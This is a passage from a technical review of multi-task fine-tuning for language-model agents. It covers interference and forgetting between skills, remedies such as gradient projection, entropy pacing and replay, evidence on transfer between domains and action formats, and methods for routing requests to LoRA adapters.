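The zeros are expected, because training one skill's adapter does not change the others. Tripling the shared adapter's rank did not reduce the loss for any skill, and the slight increase is too small to interpret with a single random seed. Separate adapters prevented forgetting only when each was assigned to one skill, because under random assignment each of the three adapters still learned all three skills in turn.

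Writing lost almost half of its gain, which was only about three points. When writing was trained first, most of the loss appeared within the first few measurements of the next stage. Searching lost more when writing followed it than when planning did, but it recovered part of the loss if planning came after writing, so later training is not always harmful.

This result applies to a team that adds skills over time. It is much weaker evidence about a uniform mixture, where every skill stays in the data and further training can reverse a loss in any of them.

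### Whether low rank makes interference worse

An adapter's rank limits the number of directions in which it can change a weight matrix. A rank-32 adapter has at most 32, so two tasks that need 20 each must share some of them. The Ortho-LoRA paper, which proposes a method for training one adapter on several tasks, argues for this reason that low rank worsens conflict between tasks.

The experiments support part of this. A higher rank helped the single adapter that Yang and colleagues trained on household tasks. Shi and colleagues needed rank 64 for searching because, with rank-32 adapters, agents repeated themselves without finishing and made unreliable tool calls. No other task was competing for those weights, so the rank limited how well the adapter learned a single skill. Shi and colleagues' single rank-128 adapter also trailed the fully fine-tuned model on research benchmarks, although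 the full model trained for five passes over the data and the adapter for three.

Research suggests that whether an adapter runs out of capacity depends mainly on the amount of training data. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised data sets but learned less efficiently when the data exceeded their capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. This makes sense if a reward for a correct answer carries far less information than a page of example text. A large mixture of supervised trajectories is therefore more likely to exceed an adapter's capacity than reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

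Capacity and interference are separate problems, as the retention test shows. A larger adapter can hold more, but nothing in it protects what it already holds. Low rank can even reduce one kind of forgetting, the loss of general abilities. Shi and colleagues tested these abilities with the agent's external tools switched off. Full fine-tuning lowered scores by 11.6 points on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, and by 15.2 points on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The rank-128 adapter lost about 0.7 and 3.0 points. A frozen base with a small correction is harder to damage, but the training recipes also differed, so rank may not account for the whole difference.

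### Remedies that keep one model

A developer who wants a single set of weights can change how the tasks' updates combine to reduce interference. The methods for doing this address different causes, so the developer should take a measurement of the kind described above before choosing one.

**Gradient projection** targets opposed gradients. When two tasks conflict, the method known as PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

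g_j′ = g_j − (g_j·g_k / ‖g_k‖²) g_k

In the two-weight example, projection changes task 1's gradient from (3, 1) to (2, 2) and task 2's from (−2, 2) to (−0.8, 2.4). A step along the new average lowers task 1's loss by 0.04 instead of 0.03, and task 2's by 0.032 instead of 0.02. Ortho-LoRA applies the same idea to the two matrices of an adapter. Projection doesn't change gradients at right angles, because they have no opposing part to remove.

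Loussouarn and colleagues tested PCGrad and a related method, CAGrad, on the platform task with 20 phases. The ordinary shared policy scored 25.54, PCGrad 28.87 and CAGrad 28.05, far below the specialists' 43.33. The gain of about three points fits their finding that conflict was a minor problem. But these are small control networks, and projection may do more for a language-model agent whose tasks truly conflict. Projection also requires a separate gradient for each task, which takes extra memory and computation when there are many tasks.

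**Advantage normalisation** is meant to stop some tasks from dominating training. An advantage is the weight that reinforcement learning gives to an attempt, positive if it did better than expected and negative if it did worse. For each task in a batch, AgentRL, a system for training one agent on many tasks, subtracts the mean of the task's advantages and divides by their standard deviation, so that advantages are on the same scale across tasks.

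GRPO standardises scores within each group of attempts at one question, but the spread of advantages can still differ between tasks. If a task is so hard that every attempt fails in three groups out of four, those groups have advantages of zero. If the outputs are equally long, the standard deviation across the whole task is then 0.5, and dividing the task's advantages by it doubles the weight of the attempts the model can learn from. This normalisation does not change how many tokens each task supplies, so a task with long outputs can still dominate training.

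**Entropy pacing** addresses the problem that a model learns some tasks faster than others. Entropy measures how spread out a model's choices are, so it is high while the model is still trying many actions and low once it has settled on a few. In *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that in mixed training the model settles early on easy tasks. They argue that this makes the shared model too certain on the harder tasks, and that updates from the harder tasks later disturb the easy ones. In their plots, the entropies of different tasks cross repeatedly, and some jump upwards late in training. These crossings alone do not prove that the tasks affect one another. Comparing the curves with those of each task trained alone would be a stronger test.

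The remedy, called EPPO, adjusts GRPO's clipping range. GRPO compares a token's new probability with its old one and stops rewarding a change once the ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Usually ε is the same for every task. EPPO sets it separately in four steps:

1. It tracks a smoothed average of each task's entropy and divides it by the task's entropy at the start of training.
2. It expresses each ratio as a number of standard deviations, z, above or below the average across tasks.
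3. It sets the task's range to ε = 0.2 × (1 + 0.4 tanh z), which always lies between 0.12 and 0.28.
4. If the task's entropy has risen since the last update, it shrinks the range further.

If the entropies of two tasks have fallen to 30% and 90% of their starting values, their z values are −1 and +1, and their ranges are about 0.14 and 0.26. The first task, which has settled, can therefore change the model less per update than the second, which is still exploring.

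Hu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on five kinds of agent task: household tasks, databases, knowledge graphs, operating-system commands and online shopping. Their AgentRL baseline, which includes advantage normalisation, raised the average success rate from 12.3% to 51.6%. That gain reflects reinforcement learning as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of normalisation. EPPO reached 54.3%. Most of its advantage came from shopping (51.3% to 57.5%) and databases (56.3% to 60.5%). Success on knowledge graphs fell slightly, from 30.0% to 29.6%. With three tasks, EPPO raised the average from 56.8% to 59.1%, and an 8-billion-parameter model gained 1.5 points.

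These gains are modest, and the reported standard deviation of 0.9 comes from four evaluations, so it does not cover variation between training runs. With five tasks, removing either part of EPPO lowered its score below the AgentRL baseline, to 48.8% without separate clipping ranges and 47.1% without the shrinking step. Either the two parts help only when combined, or results vary by several points between training runs.

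**Replay** targets overwriting. The developer keeps some data from earlier tasks and mixes it into later training. If a share p of each batch comes from the old task j and the rest from the new task k, the old task's loss changes by approximately

−η(p‖g_j‖² + (1 − p) g_j·g_k)

At first the old task's gradient is small and replay has little effect. As the new training starts to damage the old skill, that gradient grows and pulls the weights back. The mostly positive cosines that Shi and colleagues measured in joint training suggest that replay would work well for their three skills, because those skills did not conflict while all three were in the data.

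Developers may need replay even when they use specialists. Shi and colleagues continued training their writing adapter on a new kind of writing, reports based on scientific literature, without replaying any of the old data. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, fell from 3.56 to 2.76 on the new kind of writing and rose from 1.59 to 1.66 on the old kind. The planning and search adapters did not change, but the writing adapter had started to forget what it learned earlier. Replay could limit this, but the developer would have to store the old trajectories for supervised training, or keep the old environments working for reinforcement learning so that the model can make new attempts in them.

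## What tasks gain from being trained together

A shared model learns more from the same examples than separate specialists do when transfer between tasks outweighs interference. Tasks can help one another by pooling scarce data and exercising the same sub-skills. They can also regularise the model, which means discouraging it from relying on details that hold only in its training data, such as features of one format or environment.

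### Where transfer comes from

Pooled data helps most when a task has few examples of its own. *Cross-Environment Neural Reranking for Sample-Efficient Action Selection in Text-Based Agents* (2026) tests a small model that ranks an agent's candidate actions. After training on household tasks, the ranker reached 93% of its full-data performance on an online-shopping benchmark with only 9.2% of that benchmark's data. A ranker trained on both sets of tasks also beat one trained only on household tasks at those tasks, but only after the developers repeated the scarcer household examples six times.

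Agent tasks also share sub-skills such as planning, reading tool output and checking results. An agent that learns to spot an inconsistent figure in a report may get better at reading an error log. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning in a sandbox, an isolated computer where they could run commands, also improved at answering without it. On most tasks, they beat models trained without a sandbox. Training only on mathematics or only on software engineering still brought some improvement in other domains.

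One argument for training tasks together is that it regularises a model, which can otherwise learn too narrowly. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles using one prompt template, the fixed wording around each question. The model then scored 73.2% on a mathematics test with the same template and 1.8% with the template its model family normally uses. Agents can also come to depend on features of their training environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), agents trained in one environment usually improved in others too, but those trained in BabyAI, a grid world that lists the available actions at every step, came to rely on the list and got worse at long-range reasoning.

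Mixing environments makes such habits less useful, though a specialist can get some of the same benefit without training on other tasks. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), adding small amounts of irrelevant text to an agent's observations consistently made it more robust in unfamiliar domains.

### Six domains in one mixture

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for a uniform mixture. Cheng and colleagues took 3,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. Starting from base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, they used GRPO to train one model on each domain and one on all 18,000 problems. The generalist therefore had as much data for each domain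 as that domain's specialist.

At both model sizes, the generalist matched the relevant specialists on 13 tests and sometimes beat them. Mathematics, code and science improved even when the training data came from other domains. Logic, simulation and table tasks improved substantially only with their own data, although table tasks gained modestly from other domains in the larger model. Within a domain, easy tests benefited more than hard ones. For example, training on other subjects helped with short programming exercises but much less with competition programming.

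The difficulty of the training data also affected transfer. Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, using either the full range of problems or mainly hard ones. Training mainly on hard problems raised its score on the AIME 2024 competition from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, was 73.1% instead of 82.3%.

These results make severe interference between the six domains unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate amount. Several of the tests had only 200 questions, which gives a standard error of up to 3.5 points. Su and colleagues' reward-model generalist scored 2.4 to 5.9 points below its specialists, a gap that would be hard to detect on one such test. Cheng and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the best average over all 13 tests for every run, which favours a generalist. A mathematics specialist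 may have been better at mathematics at a different checkpoint.

They then trained on their full collection of about 92,000 problems. The 32-billion-parameter generalist averaged 54.2% over 17 tests, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier model trained by reinforcement learning from the same base. But that earlier model had trained mainly on mathematics, and it scored higher on AIME 2024, with 47.5% against 34.9%. The two models had different training data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of mixing tasks from that of the data.

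### Help that runs in one direction

Li and colleagues studied mathematics, code and puzzles, again with GRPO and a 7-billion-parameter base model. The table gives their average scores in each domain. The code score in the last row is calculated from the overall average.

| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 |
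| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 |
| All three | 49.8 | 73.6 | 49.7 |

Adding puzzles to the mathematics training data raised the mathematics score by 2.2 points, which could be noise because one of the three mathematics tests has only 30 questions. Adding mathematics to the puzzle training data lowered the puzzle score by 12.2 points. Some of that drop may come from less practice, because the puzzle specialist made 25 passes over its data and the mixtures containing mathematics made 12.

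The model trained on all three domains averaged 56.6% over the seven tests, the best result for any single model in the comparison. But a system that sent each test to the specialist for its domain would have averaged 59.2%. The specialists' lead comes from puzzles, and achieving it would require perfect routing.

The code score fell to 44.9% after training on mathematics and puzzles together, though training on either alone did little harm. The effect of a mixture on a third task therefore can't be predicted by adding up the effects of training on each task alone.

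### Why the order of training matters

A developer can also train one model on several domains in turn. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Domains Interact*, using a 4-billion-parameter base model and 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. They first trained on single domains. Mathematics training raised the mathematics score by 25.7 points, but logic training raised it by 24.2, so most of the gain probably came from something general, such as setting out reasoning and giving an answer in the right form. The logic score, however, rose by 76.6 points with logic training and by no more than 12.8 with training on any other domain.

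With two domains, training order strongly affected the scores. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83.3% on mathematics and 40.8% on science, slightly above the specialists' 82.8% and 38.3%. The reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%. The pattern held in all 12 three-domain sequences tested. The model scored at least 80.5% on mathematics and 35.9% on science when mathematics came before science, and at most 79.7% and 32.4% when science came before mathematics.

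The table compares the best and worst orders for mathematics, science and logic with the specialists and a mixture.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Mixture | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 70.0 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |

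The mixture's lead over the specialists comes mainly from logic. But the logic specialist scored 88.1% in this comparison and 97.7% in the single-domain experiment. The mathematics scores also differ between the two experiments, so the evaluation settings were probably different. The mixture's lead over the worst order is much larger and doesn't depend on this discrepancy.

Order matters because each update changes the point from which the next one starts. Suppose a model takes one step of size η on task A and then one on task B. By the second step, B's gradient has changed, because the weights have moved. The weights end up in a slightly different place than if B had come first, and the difference is approximately

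η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Here g is a task's gradient at the starting point and H is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The difference is tiny for a single pair of steps, but it can build up over several hundred steps on one domain. Mixed training includes every domain throughout, so these differences tend to cancel out.

Overwriting explains why science suffers when mathematics follows it, but not why mathematics also ends up worse in that order, since mathematics was trained last. The first stage may leave habits that limit what the model tries later, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only attempts that the model makes. All the science problems were multiple-choice, so the model may have learned to choose between options instead of working through a problem, as open problems require. Yang, Wang and colleagues did not test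 this or any other mechanism.

### Agents trained on several action formats

The same question arises for agents that can express one action in several ways. In *OpenHA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents with 7 billion parameters to play the video game Minecraft from screen images. One specialist wrote only key presses and mouse movements, as text. A second wrote a movement such as "go forward" before the key presses, and a third first wrote an action, an object and its position on the screen. The generalist, OpenHA, learned all three formats with about the same training budget as each specialist, 3.6 billion tokens.

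Wang and colleagues tested OpenHA in each specialist's own format on more than 800 tasks. The table gives average success rates, with OpenHA's first.

| Format | Navigation and gathering | Combat |
|---|---|---|
| Key presses as text | 27.5 against 27.0 | 31.9 against 10.0 |
| Movement first | 24.8 against 31.2 | 25.6 against 15.8 |
| Object and position first | 30.1 against 24.9 | 29.8 against 14.8 |

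OpenHA won five of the six comparisons and lost to the movement specialist on navigation and gathering. In the text format, it beat the specialist on tasks that use menus, 32.5% to 25.8%. Wang and colleagues argue that the formats help one another because they all end in the same key presses, so the model can learn that "go forward" and "approach the sheep" sometimes call for the same keys.

However, the size of OpenHA's advantage is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the object-and-position specialist scores 30.1% on navigation and gathering and 27.4% on combat, which would nearly eliminate the lead in that format. An agent that used the same format but had a separate small network choose the key presses scored 37.1% on navigation and gathering, higher than OpenHA.

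Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, had a 32-billion-parameter teacher solve tasks through three harnesses per benchmark. A harness is the software that gives a language-model agent its instructions, defines the format of its actions and returns the results. The team then trained 4-billion-parameter students on the successful trajectories from one harness or from all three.

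Students trained on one harness often lost the ability to use another. On a multi-turn function-calling test, training on one call format lowered success with another from 33.5% to 0.1%. Across four benchmarks with three harnesses each, the student trained on all three harnesses beat the specialist trained on the harness being tested in 10 of 12 cases and came within a point of it in the other two.

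The shared student had about three times as much training data as a specialist, which accounts for much of its lead. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal amounts of data on a benchmark of medical-record tasks. With 150 trajectories, the specialist scored 45.1% on its own harness and the shared student about 35%. With 108 trajectories and a different harness, the specialist scored 47.3%, while the shared student scored 43.8% or 54.5% depending on how they chose its examples. With equal data, the shared student still improved on every harness, whereas each specialist got worse on at least one it had not trained on.

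For each benchmark, Lee and colleagues also kept a fourth harness out of training. The shared student beat the worst specialist on that harness by 10 to 66 points. It did better than the untrained model on two benchmarks, about the same on function calls and worse on a set of reasoning tasks. So training on several harnesses protects against a collapse on a new one, but doesn't guarantee an improvement.

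A further experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests why. To separate skill at the task from skill with the interface, they created rehearsal examples, whose instructions contain the solution, so the student only has to carry it out through the harness. On the function-call test, the untrained student scored 44.6% on the target harness. Its score fell to 8.5% after training on successful trajectories from the other two harnesses, and to 32.5% after rehearsal alone. Training on both raised it to 58.8%, about the same as training on all three harnesses. The student had evidently learned how to do the tasks from the other harnesses, but needed practice with the target harness to use that knowledge.

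A student trained on several harnesses also kept its skills after later reinforcement learning on only one. On the medical tasks, the student trained on all three harnesses scored 68.3%, 27.3% and 56.4% on the first, second and third. After GRPO on the second harness alone, it scored 70.9%, 53.1% and 66.9%, and its score on the unseen harness fell only from 71.8% to 69.5%. GRPO on all three raised the score on the unseen harness to 78.0%. Reinforcement learning on a single harness did not cause a collapse even when it started from the untrained model. One reason may be that the learning rate was one-tenth of that in supervised training. Another may be that GRPO trains only on the tokens the model writes, while the supervised loss in this experiment also covered the harness's output.

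### What sharing saves on a robot

Even when specialists end up slightly better, a shared run can use fewer resources. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) trains a pretrained robot policy to pick up household objects in simulation. One of its methods keeps the policy frozen and trains a critic, a small network that estimates how well each action will turn out. The policy generates 32 possible actions at each decision, and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimate.

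With equal collected experience, one run on 16 tasks needed 2.9 times fewer gradient steps than 16 single-task runs for a similar improvement. The single-task experts still scored slightly higher on average, and their lead was larger on a second benchmark. The reduction in gradient steps applies to training the critic, so it might be smaller for a shared adapter, which changes the policy.

The shared runs also did better on tasks outside the training set, whereas single-task training made the robot worse at handling unfamiliar objects. With enough varied tasks, the critic-based methods beat the original policy's success rate by up to 58 points on familiar objects in new scenes and up to 39 points on new objects. Training on more objects helped with both new objects and new scenes, while training on one object in more scenes hardly helped with new objects. Transfer was stronger between objects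 that need a similar grip, such as spatulas and knives.

### Predicting transfer and testing for it

Shared skills, such as the robot's grip or Minecraft's key presses, are the most direct reason to expect transfer. For a language-model agent, the shared skill might be searching long documents. Similar adapter weights are a less reliable sign of transfer. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) explains that an adapter stores only what the base model lacks for a task, so two related tasks can produce adapters with little in common.

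Cheng et al. and Yang, Wang et al. both suggest that mathematics and science improve with almost any training because the base model saw so much of them in pretraining. Neither group measured the pretraining data, so this remains a hypothesis. A domain with poor pretraining coverage needs its own examples, but these can go into either a mixture or a specialist's training set.

A task with plenty of data gains less from being trained with other tasks. Pooling data across harnesses helped Lee and colleagues' student models when each harness supplied only tens or hundreds of trajectories, but much of the benefit disappeared when the pooled and single-harness training sets were the same size.

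A team can measure transfer directly before choosing an arrangement. For two tasks, A and B, a small test has four steps:

1. Score the base model on both tasks.
2. Train three adapters of equal rank: one on A, one on B and one on a shuffled mixture of both. Give the mixed run all the examples from both tasks and as many steps as the two single-task runs combined.
3. Score every adapter on A, on B and on any other ability the agent must keep.
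4. Subtract the A adapter's score on A from the mixed adapter's score on A. The result is the transfer from B to A. Calculate the transfer from A to B separately.

Transfer between two tasks often differs by direction. In one pair of arithmetic reasoning tasks in *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, mixing in the second task's data raised accuracy on the first by 6.0 points, while mixing in the first task's data lowered accuracy on the second by 1.3 points. Longer training can also produce a gain, so another adapter, trained on the first task alone for as many steps as the mixed run, is a useful control.

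*How code helps different tasks?* (2026) sets a demanding standard for a mixture aimed at one target task. A model trained on any one part must beat the base model, and a model trained on the mixture must beat both the one trained on the best part and the one trained on the full data set. To justify choosing a generalist over specialists, the mixed adapter should at least come close to the right specialist on every task.

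The test set must be large enough to detect the difference. With 400 test problems and success rates near 50%, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a gap of less than seven points could be due to chance. Scoring both adapters on the same problems reduces the standard error to about 2.2 points if they disagree on 20% of them. The team should also repeat the training with different seeds.

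Testing every pair among six tasks requires six single-task runs and 15 mixed runs. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into individual features, to predict transfer between domains before any fine-tuning. A team could reduce the number of runs by using such predictions to choose which pairs to test.

The test should resemble the planned training as closely as possible. *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping* (2026) describes earlier work on computer vision in which the benefit of training two tasks together did not correlate with the benefit of training on one and then the other. It also cites findings that the best groupings can change with batch size, learning rate and stage of training. Results for pairs may not extend to larger groups either. For example, code performance fell after combined training on mathematics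 and puzzles. Once the pairwise results suggest a grouping, the team should train that group together in a short run and compare it with the specialists again.

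## How a request is matched to an adapter

Specialised adapters beat a generalist only if each input reaches the right one, and real routers make mistakes. A router may choose an adapter once per request or once per token. It may be trained on examples, use a description of each adapter, or use the adapters' weights alone. The routers in this section choose among adapters that have already been trained.

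### Comparing a request with known tasks

When every request clearly belongs to one domain, a small text classifier can choose the adapter. Molavi and colleagues trained BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on at most 1,000 prompts from each of five domains. It identified the domain of new prompts 99.7% of the time. But the developer has to label the training prompts by domain and retrain the classifier whenever a domain is added.

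LoRAUTER is a router that needs no training. Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, describe five steps:

1. The developer collects a set of representative tasks, with up to 200 labelled examples of each.
2. The system tests the available adapters on each task's examples and records the best one.
3. An embedding model, which turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers, encodes some of each task's examples. The average of these lists represents the task.
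4. When a request arrives, the same model encodes it, and the router finds the three tasks most similar to it.
5. The router turns the three similarities into weights that sum to 1, runs the three tasks' adapters and adds up their outputs using those weights.

Choosing an adapter takes one embedding of the request and one comparison per task, so it doesn't slow down as the number of adapters grows. Most of the computation is in the search in step 2. Testing 1,567 adapters on 200 examples from each of 48 tasks would take about 15 million runs. Dhasade and colleagues cut the computation by more than half by testing all the adapters on a few examples and using the remaining runs on the best ones.

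On 48 language tasks, LoRAUTER averaged 101.2% of the score of each task's own adapter with a 7-billion-parameter base model, and 98.8% with a 13-billion-parameter one. Blending adapters from related tasks can therefore work about as well as using the task's own adapter, although the test had only 50 examples per task.

*LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) matches requests to adapters using the language model's internal representations. For each adapter, it passes 20 examples from the adapter's training task through the base model. At every layer that the adapter changes, it averages the examples' representations and applies the adapter to the average. The direction of the result is the adapter's prototype for that layer. For a new request, the router applies every adapter in the same way and picks the three whose outputs are closest in direction to their own prototypes. It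 chooses separately at each layer and keeps those choices for the whole response.

Scoring takes about 0.006 seconds per adapter, or 0.29 seconds for 48 adapters. At that rate, a collection of 1,567 would add more than nine seconds to every request.

LoRAWeaver averaged 50.2 on the 48 tasks with the smaller base model, compared with 58.2 when every request used its own task's adapter. When D Souza and colleagues removed that adapter from the collection, LoRAWeaver's average fell only to 47.7, so having the right adapter available evidently helped it little. LoRARetriever, a router with a trained encoder, scored 52.1 with the right adapter in the collection and 46.0 without it.

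### Letting the base model choose

In *Adaptive Minds*, Shekar and Krishnan (2026) treat adapters as tools. Each adapter has a name and a short description, and the base model reads the request and the list of adapters, then names one. To add an adapter, the developer writes a description. With 30 adapters on one GPU, the average response took about 3.5 seconds, and switching adapters took less than a millisecond.

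The base model made an acceptable choice for 59 of 60 test requests (98.3%), compared with 31.7% for keyword matching. With so few requests, the base model's true rate could plausibly be as low as 91%. Shekar and Krishnan wrote the requests themselves and included obvious clues, such as the word "regex" in requests for regular expressions. They then tried existing benchmarks, with 100 requests from each.

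| Type of request | Sent to the matching adapter |
|---|---|
| Shell commands | 97% |
| Sequence diagrams | 96% |
| Regular expressions | 94% |
| Removing personal information | 93% |
| Database questions in everyday English | 23% |
| Function calls described in everyday English | 1% |

Shekar and Krishnan defend the low figures by arguing that someone who asks who Caspar David Friedrich's student was probably wants a name, not a database query, so the base model should answer. That is reasonable for a chat assistant, but an agent asked to find a flight needs to call a function. The 23% is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper the system sends 95% of the questions from the same database benchmark to the right adapter.

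Routing can lower the score even when it sends a request to an adapter for the right subject. On 198 graduate-level science questions, a 7-billion-parameter base model scored 33.8% alone and 13.1% with the router. The router sent 168 of the questions to adapters trained to write long explanations, and their answers often didn't follow the format the test required. Learning a test's format can also make an adapter look more skilled than it is. On a test of classifying legal clauses, the base model scored 0% because it made up its own labels. The legal adapter scored 84%, mostly because it had learned the benchmark's numbering.

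### Choosing an adapter for every token

A request to write a program that solves an equation draws on both coding and mathematics, so one adapter may not suit the whole answer. A per-token router can change adapters partway through.

Arrow, a method from 2024, routes each token to adapters using only the adapters' weights. For each adapter, it finds the input direction that the product BA stretches most. At every layer, it measures how strongly a token's representation points along each adapter's direction and gives the best matches the largest weights. This assumes that an adapter responds most strongly to inputs like those it was trained on. Arrow needs no examples, but it has to score every adapter at every layer.

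Later tests suggest that the size of an adapter's response is a weak signal. When D Souza and colleagues scored adapters by the size of their response rather than its direction, LoRAWeaver's average fell by 13.3 points. A large response shows that an adapter would change the model a lot, but the change may have nothing to do with the request. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared Arrow with a router that matches text embeddings, using adapters that each store part of a long document. Arrow scored higher on one reading test (21.9 against 19.1) and lower on another (33.7% against 37.8%).

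A router can also learn which adapters to use. *MoLora* (Shah and Wagle, 2026) uses a small network called a gate, which has one hidden layer of 64 units. As in a mixture-of-experts layer, the gate scores the adapters for each token and blends the best few. For a representation of 2,048 numbers, scoring takes about 131,000 multiplications, a tiny fraction of the model's own computation. Shah and Wagle point out that a team can add an adapter without retraining the others. But the gate has one output per adapter, so it still has to learn when to use the new one.

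One 1.7-billion-parameter model had four rank-32 adapters, trained using GRPO on different kinds of reasoning. With a gate, it beat an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family by 14 points on GSM8K (school mathematics), 8 on MATH (competition mathematics), 2.5 on BBH (mixed reasoning) and 2.1 on GPQA (graduate-level science).

Shah and Wagle conclude that specialisation beats scale, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation. The small model had been trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and they describe no such training for the larger one. They also didn't train a single adapter on the mixture, either at rank 32 or at rank 128, which would match the four adapters' total size. The result is good evidence that further training can make up for a model's smaller size on these tests, but it leaves open whether four adapters are better than one.

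The gate performed as well as a version in which the developers assigned the best adapter to each domain by hand, so it selected adapters well. But each benchmark covers a single domain, so the test doesn't show whether changing adapters within an answer helps.

### Why an adapter needs its full strength

While an adapter trains, the layer adds its whole correction, BAx, to the frozen layer's output. Soft routing scales that correction down. If a router gives a mathematics adapter a weight of 0.7 and a writing adapter 0.3, the output becomes

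Wx + 0.7B₁A₁x + 0.3B₂A₂x

Suppose, for simplicity, that the adapters' corrections are added directly to the scores for the next token. The base model scores a wrong token 1.5 points above the right one, and the mathematics adapter raises the right token by 2, so at full strength the right token leads by 0.5. At a weight of 0.7 the adapter adds only 1.4, and the wrong token leads by 0.1 unless the writing adapter helps. The loss is smaller when the adapters make similar corrections. Two identical adapters weighted 0.7 and 0.3, for example, have the same effect as one at full strength. This may be why LoRAUTER does well with soft weights, since it blends adapters from similar tasks.

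Hard routing applies only the highest-scoring adapter, with a weight of 1. This keeps the adapter as it was trained but makes the router difficult to train. A small change in the router's scores usually doesn't change which adapter scores highest, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero.

Molavi and colleagues solve this with a straight-through estimator. Let p be the router's probabilities, here (0.7, 0.3), and let h be the hard choice, (1, 0). The weights that the model uses are

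Y = stop(h − p) + p

where "stop" tells the training software to treat the expression as a constant. The values are (0.3, −0.3) + (0.7, 0.3) = (1, 0), so the model runs the mathematics adapter at full strength. When the software computes the gradient, however, only p can change, so the router learns as if its probabilities had set the weights. If more of the writing adapter would have lowered the loss, its score rises, and after enough such steps it may become the top choice. The gradient is only an approximation. It also requires every adapter's output for each token during training, although the finished system runs just one.

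Each of the five frozen adapters answers prompts from its own domain. The router and a small extra adapter on the model's attention layers learn to predict those answers. The table shows percentage accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter base model.

| Choice of adapter | Mathematics | Commonsense | Medicine | Reading | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right adapter, chosen by hand | 75.4 | 76.9 | 51.1 | 84.4 | 75.7 | 72.7 |
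| Text classifier, once per request | 75.4 | 76.0 | 51.1 | 85.3 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Hard, per token | 73.6 | 75.4 | 51.5 | 83.1 | 76.7 | 72.1 |
| Soft, two adapters per token | 69.7 | 74.0 | 52.1 | 82.9 | 75.5 | 70.8 |
| Soft, one adapter per token | 63.5 | 68.3 | 52.4 | 76.7 | 67.4 | 65.7 |

Hard routing beat both soft versions and came close to choosing by hand, but the much simpler classifier did too. Differences of about a point mean little here, because the classifier chose the right adapter for every reading question and still scored 0.9 points higher than the same adapter chosen by hand. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the averages in the same order were 79.7, 79.9, 79.8, 78.3 and 77.7.

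The soft versions also retrain the five adapters, so scaling may not fully explain their lower scores. In a cleaner test, Molavi and colleagues kept the adapters frozen, trained the router with scaled outputs, and removed the scaling only at test time. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 66.5, compared with 72.1 when outputs were at full strength in both training and testing.

The extra attention adapter, which was trained on all five domains, also contributes. Without it, the same model averaged 67.5, a drop of 4.6 points. Part of the method's performance therefore comes from what is in effect a small generalist, although Molavi and colleagues present the method as learning to select. They didn't test how well one adapter trained on the whole mixture would do.

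Per-token routing was more useful when a single prompt combined a mathematics problem and a reading question. The classifier had to pick one adapter for both and scored 61.6% on the mathematics and 63.9% on the reading. Hard per-token routing scored 59.0% and 73.0%. Both methods did much worse than on single questions, and neither had been trained on combined prompts.

### Whether soft weights settle on one adapter

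Soft routing would be closer to hard routing if it usually put nearly all the weight on one adapter. Molavi and colleagues found an average weight of 0.71 on the stronger of two adapters, which they describe as close to a single choice.

*ReMix* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and the University of Illinois, measures how widely weight is spread across adapters using the effective support size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if one adapter has all the weight and 8 if eight adapters share it equally. For weights of 0.71 and 0.29 it is 1.7, so the second adapter still contributes substantially.

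Qiu and colleagues prove that a router can start out heavily concentrated on a few adapters. In their example, with eight adapters and a 1,024-dimensional representation, the effective support size is at most 2 with a probability of at least 84%. But the example assumes that the router's initial weights have a standard deviation of 1. A common initialisation scheme would use about 0.04, which raises the bound above 8, the total number of adapters, so it no longer shows any concentration.

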